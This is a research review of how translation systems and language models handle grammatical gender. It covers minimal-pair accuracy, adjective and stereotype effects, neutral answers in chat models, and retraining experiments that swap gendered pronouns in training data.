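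For men's occupations, Llama 2 was right in 90.2 percent of the sentences with "he" and 9.9 percent of those with "she". A pair counts as right only if both sentences are right, so Llama 2 can't get more than 9.9 percent of these pairs right. Five of the six systems did clearly better on pairs with women's occupations, because "he" overrides the stereotype of a female librarian more easily than "she" overrides that of a male mechanic. The sixth, TowerInstruct, did equally well on both.

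Across WinoMT, TowerInstruct was more accurate than Llama 2 for women (52.0 percent versus 23.3 percent) but less accurate for men (72.9 percent versus 80.8 percent). TowerInstruct also had the most nouns with no detected gender, and a single undetected noun makes the whole pair count as wrong, so its true MPA is probably somewhat higher. Manna and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions hold even if every undetected noun had the right gender.

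These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the tested version of NLLB-200 has only 600 million parameters. We therefore can't infer the scores of current leading systems from these results. But the results do show that a model can translate well overall and still get gender wrong, since TowerInstruct's developers had reported that it matched GPT-4 on several translation benchmarks.

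*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence that systems underuse what a sentence states. It tested how systems translate MT-GenEval sentences that contain a gender cue. Accuracy averaged 59.2 percent under a strict rule that requires a word of the correct gender in the translation, and rose to 65.2 percent when an instruction repeated the person's gender. The instruction added no information, so a system that already made full use of the sentence would not have improved.

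### The gender a system falls back on

A low MPA doesn't show which gender a system chooses when it ignores the pronoun. In 2026, Manna and colleagues therefore added a measure called Prior Bias, the balance of masculine and feminine nouns in translations of the sentences rewritten with "they". The masculine share was 85.3 percent for Llama 2, 85.6 percent for TowerBase and 75.2 percent for TowerInstruct. Rescigno and colleagues' counts for people of ambiguous gender give a similar 86 percent for TowerLLM, the family that includes both Tower models.

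Prior Bias combines the masculine default with stereotypes about occupations. A system could reach 75 percent by making three quarters of the people in every occupation men, or by making everyone in men's occupations a man and half the people in women's occupations men. Separate figures for men's and women's occupations would distinguish these cases.

The measure also records only which form the system wrote, not how strongly it preferred it, so we can't tell from it how strongly the system would have to respond to "she" to write the feminine form.

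### Does the model attend to the pronoun?

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' internal computations in both studies. All six models are transformers, which build up a representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions set by attention weights. Each of a transformer's many layers contains units called heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. If a model relies on "she" to choose the gender of its translation of "the librarian", some heads should give the pronoun a high weight when they process the noun.

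In 2025 the researchers measured these weights in the part of each system that reads the English sentence, using only pairs that the system had translated correctly. The sentences averaged about 13 words, so equal weights would give the pronoun about 0.08. In OPUS-MT a single head in an early layer stood out, while NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two such heads in later layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads concentrated their attention on feminine pronouns, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and spread over more heads. This may be because a model defaults to the masculine, so it has to use "she" to produce a feminine form but can produce a masculine one without using "he".

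The 2026 study measured the attention weight on the feminine pronoun while the model was writing the Italian noun and its article. It used 195 correct pairs for each model, which is how many TowerBase had. In the attention head with the largest increase, the average weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models were writing the noun for the other person in the sentence, the same head gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04, so it did not give the pronoun a high weight for every noun in the same sentence.

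The same figures show that attention explains little by itself. Most of the increase in attention weight came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, where MPA fell slightly. MPA then tripled between TowerBase and TowerInstruct, although the weight hardly changed. Manna and colleagues suggest that the further training helped the model identify the pronoun, but that only instruction tuning led the model to use that pronoun. That is possible, but as they point out, their evidence is correlational.

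Both analyses also left out the pairs that the models got wrong. If the weights are just as high in those pairs, high weights can't explain the successes. In the 2025 study, most of the correct pairs involved women's occupations, so "she" appeared mainly in stereotypical sentences. The concentrated attention to "she" may partly reflect familiar combinations such as a female librarian.

### How an adjective can complete a pair

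Both sentences in a minimal pair contain the same adjective or none, so MPA doesn't test whether the adjective matters. An adjective can still change the score without changing how the system responds to the pronoun.

Suppose a system adds up its evidence as log-odds of the feminine form, and writes the feminine when the total is above zero and the masculine when it is below. Its masculine default and the word "mechanic" each contribute −1. "She" adds 1.5 and "he" subtracts 1.5. A feminine adjective such as "bubbly" adds 0.8, and a masculine one such as "grizzled" subtracts 0.8.

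| Adjective | Total with "she" | Form written | Total with "he" | Form written | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | masculine | −3.5 | masculine | no |
| bubbly | +0.3 | feminine | −2.7 | masculine | yes |
| grizzled | −1.3 | masculine | −4.3 | masculine | no |

The difference between "she" and "he" is 3.0 in every row, so the system responds equally strongly to the pronoun. "Bubbly" raises both totals by the same amount, which puts zero between them. A tester who used only feminine adjectives would conclude that the system follows the pronoun for mechanics, and one who used only masculine adjectives would conclude that it doesn't.

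The effect is reversed for women's occupations. If "hairdresser" contributes +2, the totals without an adjective are 2.5 for "she" and −0.5 for "he", and the pair is correct. Adding "bubbly" raises the total for "he" to 0.3, so the model treats the man as a woman and the pair becomes incorrect. In a test with equal numbers of mechanics and hairdressers, adding "bubbly" would change the result of every pair but leave MPA at 50 percent.

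A shift in the default can raise MPA in the same way. Such a shift alone could explain why TowerInstruct, whose masculine default was weaker than Llama 2's, gained accuracy on women and lost some on men.

If undetected nouns were equally common with both pronouns, a rough calculation from the published accuracies suggests that replacing "he" with "she" multiplied the odds of a feminine noun by about 2.9 in Llama 2, 2.3 in TowerBase and 7.5 in TowerInstruct. A change in the default gender alone would have left this factor roughly unchanged, so TowerInstruct also seems to respond more strongly to the pronoun.

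### Four combinations instead of two

A stricter test combines both pronouns with both kinds of adjective. The mechanic item then has four versions, with "bubbly" and "grizzled" each paired with "she" and "he". The item counts as correct only if all four translations have the right gender. Random guessing would pass 1 item in 16 on average. A system that always follows the adjective, the occupation or its default gender would pass none.

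In the additive model, a system passes if

p > |b| + a

Here p is the strength of the pronoun, b is the default plus the occupation, and a is the strength of the adjective. When the default, occupation and adjective all point the other way, the pronoun has to outweigh them combined. For the mechanic, that takes a p above 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, but the invented system's p is 1.5. An ordinary minimal pair without an adjective requires only that p exceed |b|, which is 2 for the mechanic.

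The test's difficulty depends on how strongly its adjectives lean towards one gender. If a pair of words barely leans either way, a is close to zero and the four combinations add almost nothing to MPA. Testers should therefore publish the adjectives' gender scores with the results.

A system can also pass while the adjective influences it. If p were 4, the system would have a 94 percent chance of choosing the feminine form for the mechanic called "she" with "bubbly" and a 77 percent chance with "grizzled". All four translations would be correct, but the adjective would shift the probability by 17 points. With a longer sentence or a stronger default, that influence might cause an error.

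For this reason, testers should report the effects of the pronoun and the adjective separately, as well as the share of items passed. The pronoun's effect is the difference in log-odds between "she" and "he" with the same adjective. The adjective's effect is the difference in log-odds between feminine and masculine adjectives with the same pronoun. Testers can calculate both from the accuracies that Troles and Schmid measured for WiBeMT.

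| English to German, July 2020 | Effect of the pronoun | Effect of the adjective with "she" | Effect of the adjective with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Google | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

DeepL responded most strongly to the pronoun and made the fewest gender errors of the three systems, but it also had the largest adjective effect. A tester who looked only at adjectives would therefore rank it last. Google was the least sensitive to both the choice of adjective and the pronoun.

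In each system, the adjective had about the same effect with "she" as with "he". This is consistent with the additive model, so the model seems a reasonable approximation for comparing the two lists of adjectives. But it doesn't account for the effect of adding an adjective from either list to a sentence that had none, which made all three systems respond more strongly to the pronoun. The small effects for Microsoft and Google are uncertain because so many of their translations with masculine adjectives were unusable.

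The published totals don't show exactly how many sentences would pass in all four versions, but they give a range. DeepL's error rates for the four versions add up to 44 percent, so if no sentence failed in more than one version, 56 percent would pass in all four. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 84 percent would. Finding the exact figure would require the sentence-by-sentence results.

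### The dispute over Winograd schemas

Winogender and WinoBias are modeled on older puzzles called Winograd schemas, and researchers have argued about whether a system that picks the right person for a pronoun in those puzzles has understood the sentence. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the history of this argument in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The original example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators.

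Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. Because the two sentences differ in only a word or two, a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gets one of them wrong. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a system could solve from words that often occur together. For example, he excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same texts.

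*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) calls this rule the least achievable of the constraints. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection (13.6 percent) broke it. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs but not of trees.

By 2019 language models were answering more than 90 percent of the sentences correctly. Kocijan and colleagues, including some of the challenge's creators, concluded that solving it does not demonstrate commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

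Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested how much of the success came from associations. They gave credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, the same principle as MPA. Under this rule, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. They then deleted the two nouns that the pronoun could refer to, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could work out the answer from such a fragment, but when the model had to choose between the nouns, it still got both sentences right in 40 percent of the pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

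Tests of gender can use the same kind of control. If a tester deletes the clause with the pronoun and the system still writes the gender that the pronoun would have required, the associations were enough to produce it. Elazar and colleagues also warn that grouping sentences doesn't help if a shortcut solves every sentence in the group, and this applies to the four-combination test too.

Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, did the opposite and removed gender as a cue. They collected 8,724 passages from Wikipedia, film subtitles and Reddit, and changed names where necessary so that both people had the same gender. In "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him", "he" is Paulo. Swapping the names should change the answer to Alex. A rule-based system never changed its answer when the researchers swapped the names, so it had ignored the situation described.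 The other systems changed theirs in 62 to 78 percent of cases.

A system can change its answer and still be wrong. The system that changed its answers most often did so in 78 percent of cases but was right only 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. MPA avoids this problem by requiring both answers to be correct. Training on the swapped passages helped one model, BERT, raising its accuracy from 61 to 71 percent and its rate of changed answers from 69 to 89 percent. Such training may teach a model to use context, but it also makes the test easier, because the model has already been trained on the kind of change the test makes.

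Success on constructed sentences may not carry over to ordinary text either. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) compared language models with specialized coreference systems on eleven datasets. The language models were better at Winograd schemas, but the specialized systems were better at some pronouns in naturally occurring text, which researchers had considered easier. Porada's thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), includes this work and adds that language models often fail when a test changes slightly in ways that wouldn't trouble a person.

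### What a pass would establish

If a system passed the four-combination test for nearly all occupations, that would show that in short sentences like these, the pronoun outweighs the system's default gender, the occupation's gender association, and adjectives as strong as those tested. The system could still have all of those associations, and they would decide the gender whenever a sentence didn't specify it.

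Passing all four combinations also would not show that the system had linked the pronoun to the right person. Most WinoMT sentences contain only one gendered pronoun, so a system could pass by applying that pronoun's gender to everyone in the sentence. After extra training, the English–German system of Saunders and colleagues increasingly applied the pronoun's gender in this way.

Adding a second pronoun of the other gender exposes a system that makes everyone the same gender. In "The bubbly mechanic finished her coffee before the customer parked his car", an Italian translation should make the mechanic female and the customer male. If the pronouns are swapped, both genders have to change. Such a system gets one person wrong in each version.

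Language models have trouble with a similar task in English. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) introduced a person with a pronoun, added up to five sentences about somebody else with a different pronoun, and then asked models for the pronoun of the person introduced first. A single added sentence lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percent, according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026). People made almost no errors. So a model that answered correctly without the added sentence may have just repeated the only pronoun in the text.

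German should make this easier because the occupation noun shows the gender, as in "die Tierärztin" for a female vet. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. When the text mentioned no one else, the models almost always matched "he" and "she" to the noun. Adding sentences about another person still lowered their accuracy sharply, whereas human annotators got all 600 of the items they checked right. Between 57 and 95 percent of the models' errors repeated the other person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of added sentences. Stereotypes had only a weak effect. Copying is therefore a third explanation for a model's answers, besides comprehension and association, and a test that varies only occupations and adjectives can't detect it.

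In 2013 several researchers suggested that systems should have to explain their answers to Winograd schemas, so that they couldn't succeed by tricks. Reasoning models now write out their steps before answering. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on six sets of pronoun problems rose by 31 percent in relative terms, but where guessing was a meaningful baseline, most models scored only slightly above it after the training.

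Gautam also read the reasoning behind 116 answers that had become correct. It looked plausible in 78 percent of cases, but some of the plausible reasoning relied on gender stereotypes. Even plausible reasoning may not reflect what the model relied on, so a tester would still have to change the pronoun and the adjective and see whether the answer changes.

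## Testing chat models, which can answer neutrally or decline

A chat assistant continuing a story about a bubbly mechanic can write "she", "he" or "they", offer both gendered versions, ask which gender the user means, or decline to guess. TowerInstruct also follows instructions, but it is a translation model, so its translation has to include some form of the noun. A neutral answer is often best when the text leaves the gender open, but it can be a way of avoiding the gender when the text states it.

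Chat models are also harder to measure precisely. Chen, West and Gonen could compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" only in models without instruction tuning. The tuned versions gave both words almost no probability at the point measured, probably because the chat format made a formatting marker more likely there. The researchers therefore also collected ten answers to each prompt and used keywords to sort them as female, male or neutral. They checked 18,240 answers and found 57 errors, all of them gendered answers, such as "98% are men", that the keywords had missed.

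### Neutral answers as a third outcome

Leaving out neutral answers can make it look as if there is an effect when there isn't, or hide a real effect. In this invented example, a tester collects 100 answers for each combination of model, occupation and adjective.

| Model and sentence | "She" | "He" | Neutral or declined | Feminine share of gendered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, punctual mechanic | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
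| Model 1, bubbly mechanic | 2 | 18 | 80 | 10% |
| Model 1, punctual nurse | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Model 1, bubbly nurse | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| **Model 1, punctual, both jobs** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| **Model 1, bubbly, both jobs** | 92 | 28 | 80 | 77% |
| Model 2, punctual mechanic | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% |
| Model 2, bubbly mechanic | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0% |

When Model 1 chooses a gender, "bubbly" makes no difference for either occupation. But the model declines to guess for most mechanics described as bubbly, so most of the remaining answers are about nurses. The feminine share for the two occupations combined therefore rises by 27 points, even though the number of "she" answers falls. With Model 2, "bubbly" eliminates 50 of the 60 "he" answers, but the feminine share stays at zero.

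Testers should therefore report all three shares for each combination of pronoun, occupation and adjective. They can then see how often the model chose a gender and, within each occupation, which gender it chose. A multinomial model, which estimates the probability of each of the three outcomes, can replace the two-outcome logistic model. Recording "they", double answers, questions and refusals separately also helps, because some are more useful to the user than others. Refusals can also depend on the question, as in GAPA, where they were much more common for non-binary people.

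### Rewriting texts with and without a stated gender

Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *ProText* that two chat models usually kept a gender that a text stated but often added one when the text stated none. They had 100 native English speakers write 640 texts, averaging 66 words. Each text refers to its main person by a name, occupation, title or kinship term, which may be stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The text then uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In late April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text in both a journalistic and a humorous style.

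When the original contained "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5 percent of the time. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. For example, Gemini's version called a social worker "her" and a "nice lady" when the original had no pronoun. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models added masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones.

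The low error rate for stated genders comes from a fairly easy task, since the model can copy the pronoun and most of the texts focus on one person. Errors were most common with titles and kinship terms, but some of those texts contain conflicting cues. One calls Mrs. Thompson "they", and GPT-4o changed this to "she". That change differs from guessing a social worker's gender, because "Mrs." is an explicit gender word.

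The models sometimes replaced a stated gender with neutral wording, changing "he" to "they" for a florist and a hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype or the occupation had no strong stereotype. They did not count it as misgendering, though they note that some people may experience it that way. Such cases were rare, but tests should count neutral answers separately, because a model that keeps "he" for mechanics and changes it to "they" for florists is following a stereotype without writing the wrong gender.

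In one ProText example, a first-person text mentions hunting but not the writer's gender, and GPT-4o's article describes a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. This resembles the effect of a verb cue, but ProText did not vary the activity, so hunting may not be the reason for the masculine pronoun.

### How the prompt changes the answer

Kumar and colleagues excluded neutral answers by allowing their five open models only a masculine or a feminine pronoun. More than 99.5 percent of the answers were one of these two pronouns. Half of the prompts listed the masculine pronoun first, and half listed the feminine one first. For sentences without added context, this order generally predicted the models' choices better than the stereotype of the role did. If a tester always lists the pronouns in the same order, a preference for the first or second option may therefore look like a gender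 preference.

A test that offers only "he" and "she" also hides a preference for "they". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* lists the pronoun to which each of ten open models gave the highest probability for various occupations. For accountants, architects and chefs, it was "they" in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, "she" in OLMo 7B and "he" in the other eight. Such a preference for "they" is unusual, however, as *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* found in 2025 that the 22 models it tested generally underused the pronoun.

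Bartl and colleagues' adapted reading experiment included a neutral option, "people", alongside "men" and "women" for referring back to a group. They combined 34 sets of nouns, such as "sportsmen", "sportswomen" and "athletes", with 44 sentence frames. Qwen2.5 32B generally gave the highest probability to the word that matched the stated gender, but after a feminine noun, "men" was about 1.3 times as probable as "people". In a version with singular nouns and pronouns, "they" was about an eighth as probable as "he" after a neutral noun such as "athlete".

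The results also depended on how bias was measured. In German, Leo Mistral 7B always gave "Männer" (men) a higher probability than "Frauen" (women), even after a feminine noun such as "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). The masculine bias was weaker when the model wrote its own continuations, perhaps because it often repeated the original noun. The study, from February 2025, mainly used models that continue text, so its results may not carry over to chat assistants.

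GPT-4o's gender preference reversed between two tasks. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) had it complete sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with "him" or "her", and it chose "him" 72 percent of the time. In stories about people with various occupations, it wrote mostly about women.

### More women, but the same stereotypes

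In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. For every model, the median share of male characters across the occupations was below 20 percent, compared with a median of 47 percent men in US employment figures.

This looks like over-correction, a shift past balance towards the gender that older systems underrepresented. But the models' ranking of occupations by share of men still followed human stereotypes, and more closely than it followed employment figures. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.64 against stereotype ratings and 0.54 against employment. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 0.57 and 0.54.

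A feminine default can hide the effect of a feminine adjective, as a masculine default does. If 90 percent of the mechanics in a model's answers are women, an adjective that triples the odds of a woman raises the share only to 96 percent. A masculine adjective of the same strength lowers it to 75 percent. Testers therefore need both kinds of adjective, or they may wrongly conclude that adjectives don't affect the model's choices.

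Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that the shift came from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, made men the main characters in 82 percent of its stories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, from October 2026, offers a better comparison because it follows one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. The model wrote stories about people whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of assistant training, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third, but occupational stereotypes persisted.

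The first increase may partly reflect a change of prompt, since the base model can't follow instructions and had to continue a first-person text. The prompt did not change for the later increases. The base model's share of women was already higher than the employment figures for nearly all of 84 occupations, so assistant training was not the only cause of the high share.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

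In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning leads models to decline to guess more often. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions with a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an option such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct. In half of the tests, they also told the model to think step by step.

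Their bias score compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical answers. The published values are possible only if the score leaves out "cannot be determined" answers. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, got −1, the most anti-stereotypical score possible, on a test where it answered "cannot be determined" 99.9 percent of the time. The last column below includes those answers in the total.

| Model and test | "Cannot be determined", without → with reasoning | Bias score among the other answers | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical, share of all answers |
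|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BBQ | 43% → 76% | 0.24 → 0.06 | 13 → 1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StereoSet | 82% → 75% | 0.66 → 0.42 | 12 → 11 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, SocioEconomicQA | 97% → 93% | 0.71 → 0.71 | 2 → 5 points |
| QwQ, SocioEconomicQA | 85% → 68% | 0.69 → 0.70 | 10 → 22 points |

Reasoning helped Llama on this test. For QwQ, a model trained specifically for reasoning, the surplus of stereotypical answers more than doubled because the model guessed more often. The bias score barely changed, so it did not show this increase.

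The models' written reasoning was logically coherent about as often before biased answers as before neutral ones. Pearman and colleagues found this by training classifiers on 257 hand-labeled examples and applying them to the other 27,308 pieces of reasoning.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced bias in GPT and Claude models but did not significantly change it in Gemini and Llama. It measured associations with social groups in general, including racial stereotypes, so its results may not apply to pronouns.

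### What is known about adjectives and verbs in chat models

Direct evidence on descriptive words is scarce. Sabir and Sharma conclude that action verbs lean towards masculine pronouns, but they did not change the verbs in GPT-4o's sentences. They took the probability that GPT-2 XL, a much older model, gave to each pronoun and adjusted it with word embeddings:

score = P(pronoun)^(1 − similarity of the verb to the pronoun)

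The similarity comes from the embedding, so the score can't show whether GPT-4o would choose a different pronoun after a different verb. The result also varies by embedding, with verbs favoring men in three of the five tested and women in the other two.

Guilbeault and Desikan studied word associations, which avoid refusals because the prompts don't ask about gender. They used an existing dataset in which Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral each named three words that came to mind for more than 10,000 cue words, and scored the gender leaning of the answers with twelve other models. More abstract cues led to more masculine associations. The average correlation between a cue's concreteness and the masculine leaning of its associations was −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude and −0.14 for Mistral, compared with −0.18 for people.

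These correlations explain less than 5 percent of the variation, and one of the twelve scoring models gave the opposite result for all three chat models. Still, the study suggests that an abstract verb such as "justify" might indirectly make "he" more likely by leading a model to write other words associated with men. The association task can't test whether those words make "he" more likely, because it doesn't require the model to choose a person's gender. The study appeared in November 2026, but its chat models are considerably older.

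Chen, West and Gonen tested models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Flash with sentences about someone shopping at a cosmetics store or walking past it. In the models' written answers, a passing mention had 73 percent of the effect of direct involvement. The person was always "someone", so the sentences never stated a gender that conflicted with the cue.

No published study seems to have varied the adjectives or verbs in texts given to a chat model while keeping "she" or "he" fixed, including for the leading models of late 2026. ProText's rewriting task would suit such a study. A tester could write short texts about a mechanic called "she", describe her as bubbly in some and grizzled in others, ask the model to rewrite them, and count "she", "he" and neutral wording in the results. If "she" became "they" more often with "grizzled" than with "bubbly", the adjective would have made the model less likely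 to keep the stated gender, even if it never wrote "he".

### Test sentences in the training data

A model may do well on a published test because it saw the sentences in training. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that many Winograd sentences have appeared since 2012 in web text used to train language models, and that scores drop markedly when researchers minimize this overlap. WinoBias, Winogender and WinoMT have also been public for years. To limit exposure, Gautam and colleagues did not release WinoPron as plain text and avoided testing closed models whose providers might train on the sentences. They still advise caution with models trained on data from after August 2024.

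A model that saw a test with a neutral option during training can learn from it when to decline. Pearman and colleagues found that models withheld a guess most often on BBQ, a well-known test from 2021. Some of the models' written reasoning copied text word for word from another part of BBQ that was not in the prompt. Openly biased statements appeared only with SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers say was released after the models' training data ended. The tests also cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap but not the copied text.

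A WinoMT sentence is still recognizable after a tester adds "bubbly", because the rest of it is unchanged. A model that has learned to be careful with such sentences may follow the pronoun there but give more weight to the adjective in ordinary text. A tester can check for this by writing new sentences with the same structure, occupations and adjectives, and running both sets before publishing the new one. If the adjective has a larger effect in the new sentences, the published ones probably understate its effect.

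## Tracing the effect to the training data and the model's inner workings

If "bubbly" occurs mostly near "she" in the training text and also makes a model more likely to write "she", that pairing may have caused the model's choice, but the match alone doesn't prove it. "Bubbly" also occurs near names, hobbies and occupations associated with women, and the model may have learned the association from those. To show a cause, researchers have to change something and see how the model's output changes. They can edit the training text and retrain the model, or change the numbers inside a trained model while it runs.

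Both methods require open models, and retraining is expensive, so the evidence comes from small models. The largest in the experiments below has 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. The existing retraining experiments concern pronouns and occupations, and no one seems to have run one on adjectives or verbs yet.

### Swapping pronouns in the training data

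Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released the training text in its exact order, along with 154 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of each model. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used these to repeat the end of the training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, leaving the text and its order otherwise unchanged. They repeated the last 7 percent of the training, or 21 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21 percent.

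The test used the stereotypical WinoBias sentences, with each pronoun replaced by the occupation it refers to, as in "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model had to choose "him" or "her" to replace the second "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no preference. The swap lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model's score fell from above 0.5 to below it. The swap also made the models prefer the stereotypical version less often on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one version is more stereotypical. The models lost little general ability, as measured by LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

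Since the rest of the training was identical, this is causal evidence that the pronouns in the text affect a model's gender choices. It is weaker evidence about the link between particular occupations and genders. Half of the stereotypical WinoBias sentences are about women's occupations, so a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5, the same as a model with no preference. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a new feminine default. A feminine default can't explain the largest model's score, because a score below 0.5 means choosing "her" more often for movers than for librarians. The model may have done so because text about men's occupations contained more masculine pronouns to replace. The test sentences also no longer stated a gender, so the results don't show whether the model would have followed a pronoun in the sentence.

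Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change and kept the pronouns in the test sentences. They asked two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which occupation the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence referred to. They selected the sentence pairs that a model, at one checkpoint, got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other. Then they found the documents that mentioned those occupations in the stretch of training text leading up to that checkpoint, and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They went back to the start of that stretch and retrained the model on the edited text.

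| Model and occupations | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, men's occupations | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion, women's occupations | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion, men's occupations | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion, women's occupations | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

After retraining, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases, and it shrank more in the smaller model. A general shift towards "she" can't explain this, because the researchers changed "she" to "he" for women's occupations. The model also had to name an occupation, so preferring one pronoun would not have helped.

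Nadkarni and colleagues found that retraining on the same text produced slightly different models, so they ran each version three times and compared the results with models retrained on the original text. This comparison is essential here, since sentences chosen because a model got them wrong after one run would probably look less biased after a second run over the same text.

The changed documents caused only part of the gap. The same paper found this for facts too. When the researchers removed documents in which two terms such as "Paris" and "France" appeared together, the models learned fewer facts connecting such terms. Their accuracy still stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Earlier text or less direct connections may account for the rest.

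The experiment has two other limits. A pronoun counted if it occurred anywhere in a document that mentioned the occupation, so the "she" in a text about a mechanic could have referred to a customer. The researchers also retrained the models for only 500 or 150 steps near the beginning of training, when models change quickly, so a finished model might respond less.

Another approach is to add text instead of replacing it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on about as much language as a child encounters. For every sentence with a gendered word, it added a copy with the gender reversed, enlarging the corpus by about 59 percent. Bias normally grew steadily during training, but the reversed copies prevented this. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the effect came from the gender balance, not the repetition. The models were slower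 at first to learn some aspects of language but nearly caught up, and results were similar across several random starting points. The effect can depend on the rest of the system, however. Gender-swapped training data narrowed the gap for most of Dawkins's coreference systems but widened it for the one with Hard Debias embeddings.

Swapping only the pronouns produces text in which "Mr. Smith" is "she" and a father loves "her" children. A model trained on such text may learn that pronouns don't have to agree with explicit gender words, and these tests could miss that. LAMBADA would show whether the model had become much worse at predicting words in general, but it doesn't specifically test whether the model still uses "he" for a father. Swapping every gendered word in a sentence avoids this mismatch.

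Nadkarni and colleagues' method would also work for adjectives. A researcher could find the documents in which "bubbly" occurs with "she", change the gendered words in half of them, and retrain the model. If "bubbly" then had less influence on the gender the model chose for a mechanic, while an adjective such as "perky" kept its influence, the original text would be at least part of the cause.

### Word counts and voices in speech translation

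Counting how often each form of a word occurs in the training data takes much less computation than retraining, but it shows only whether the counts match the model's choices. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* reports that they did not match closely in its speech translation models, for words that refer to the speaker. For example, translating "I have become a student" into Italian requires either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). The English words don't state the speaker's gender, but the speaker's voice may suggest it.

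When the study's more accurate kind of model produced a feminine form, that form was less common in the training data than the masculine one for 88 percent of the words in Spanish, 86 percent in French and 92 percent in Italian. How often each form appeared may still have influenced the model, because a woman's voice could have outweighed that influence.

To separate the two influences, the researchers replaced the audio information with zeros, so the part of the model that writes the translation had to rely on what it had learned about the target language. On average, 68 to 71 percent of the relevant words in the training data were masculine, depending on the language, but without the audio the model gave the masculine form 74 to 81 percent of the probability. In one example, the masculine "diventato" made up 57 percent of the occurrences in the training data, and the model gave it 85 percent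 of the probability without the audio. With the audio, the model gave the feminine "diventata" 99 percent.

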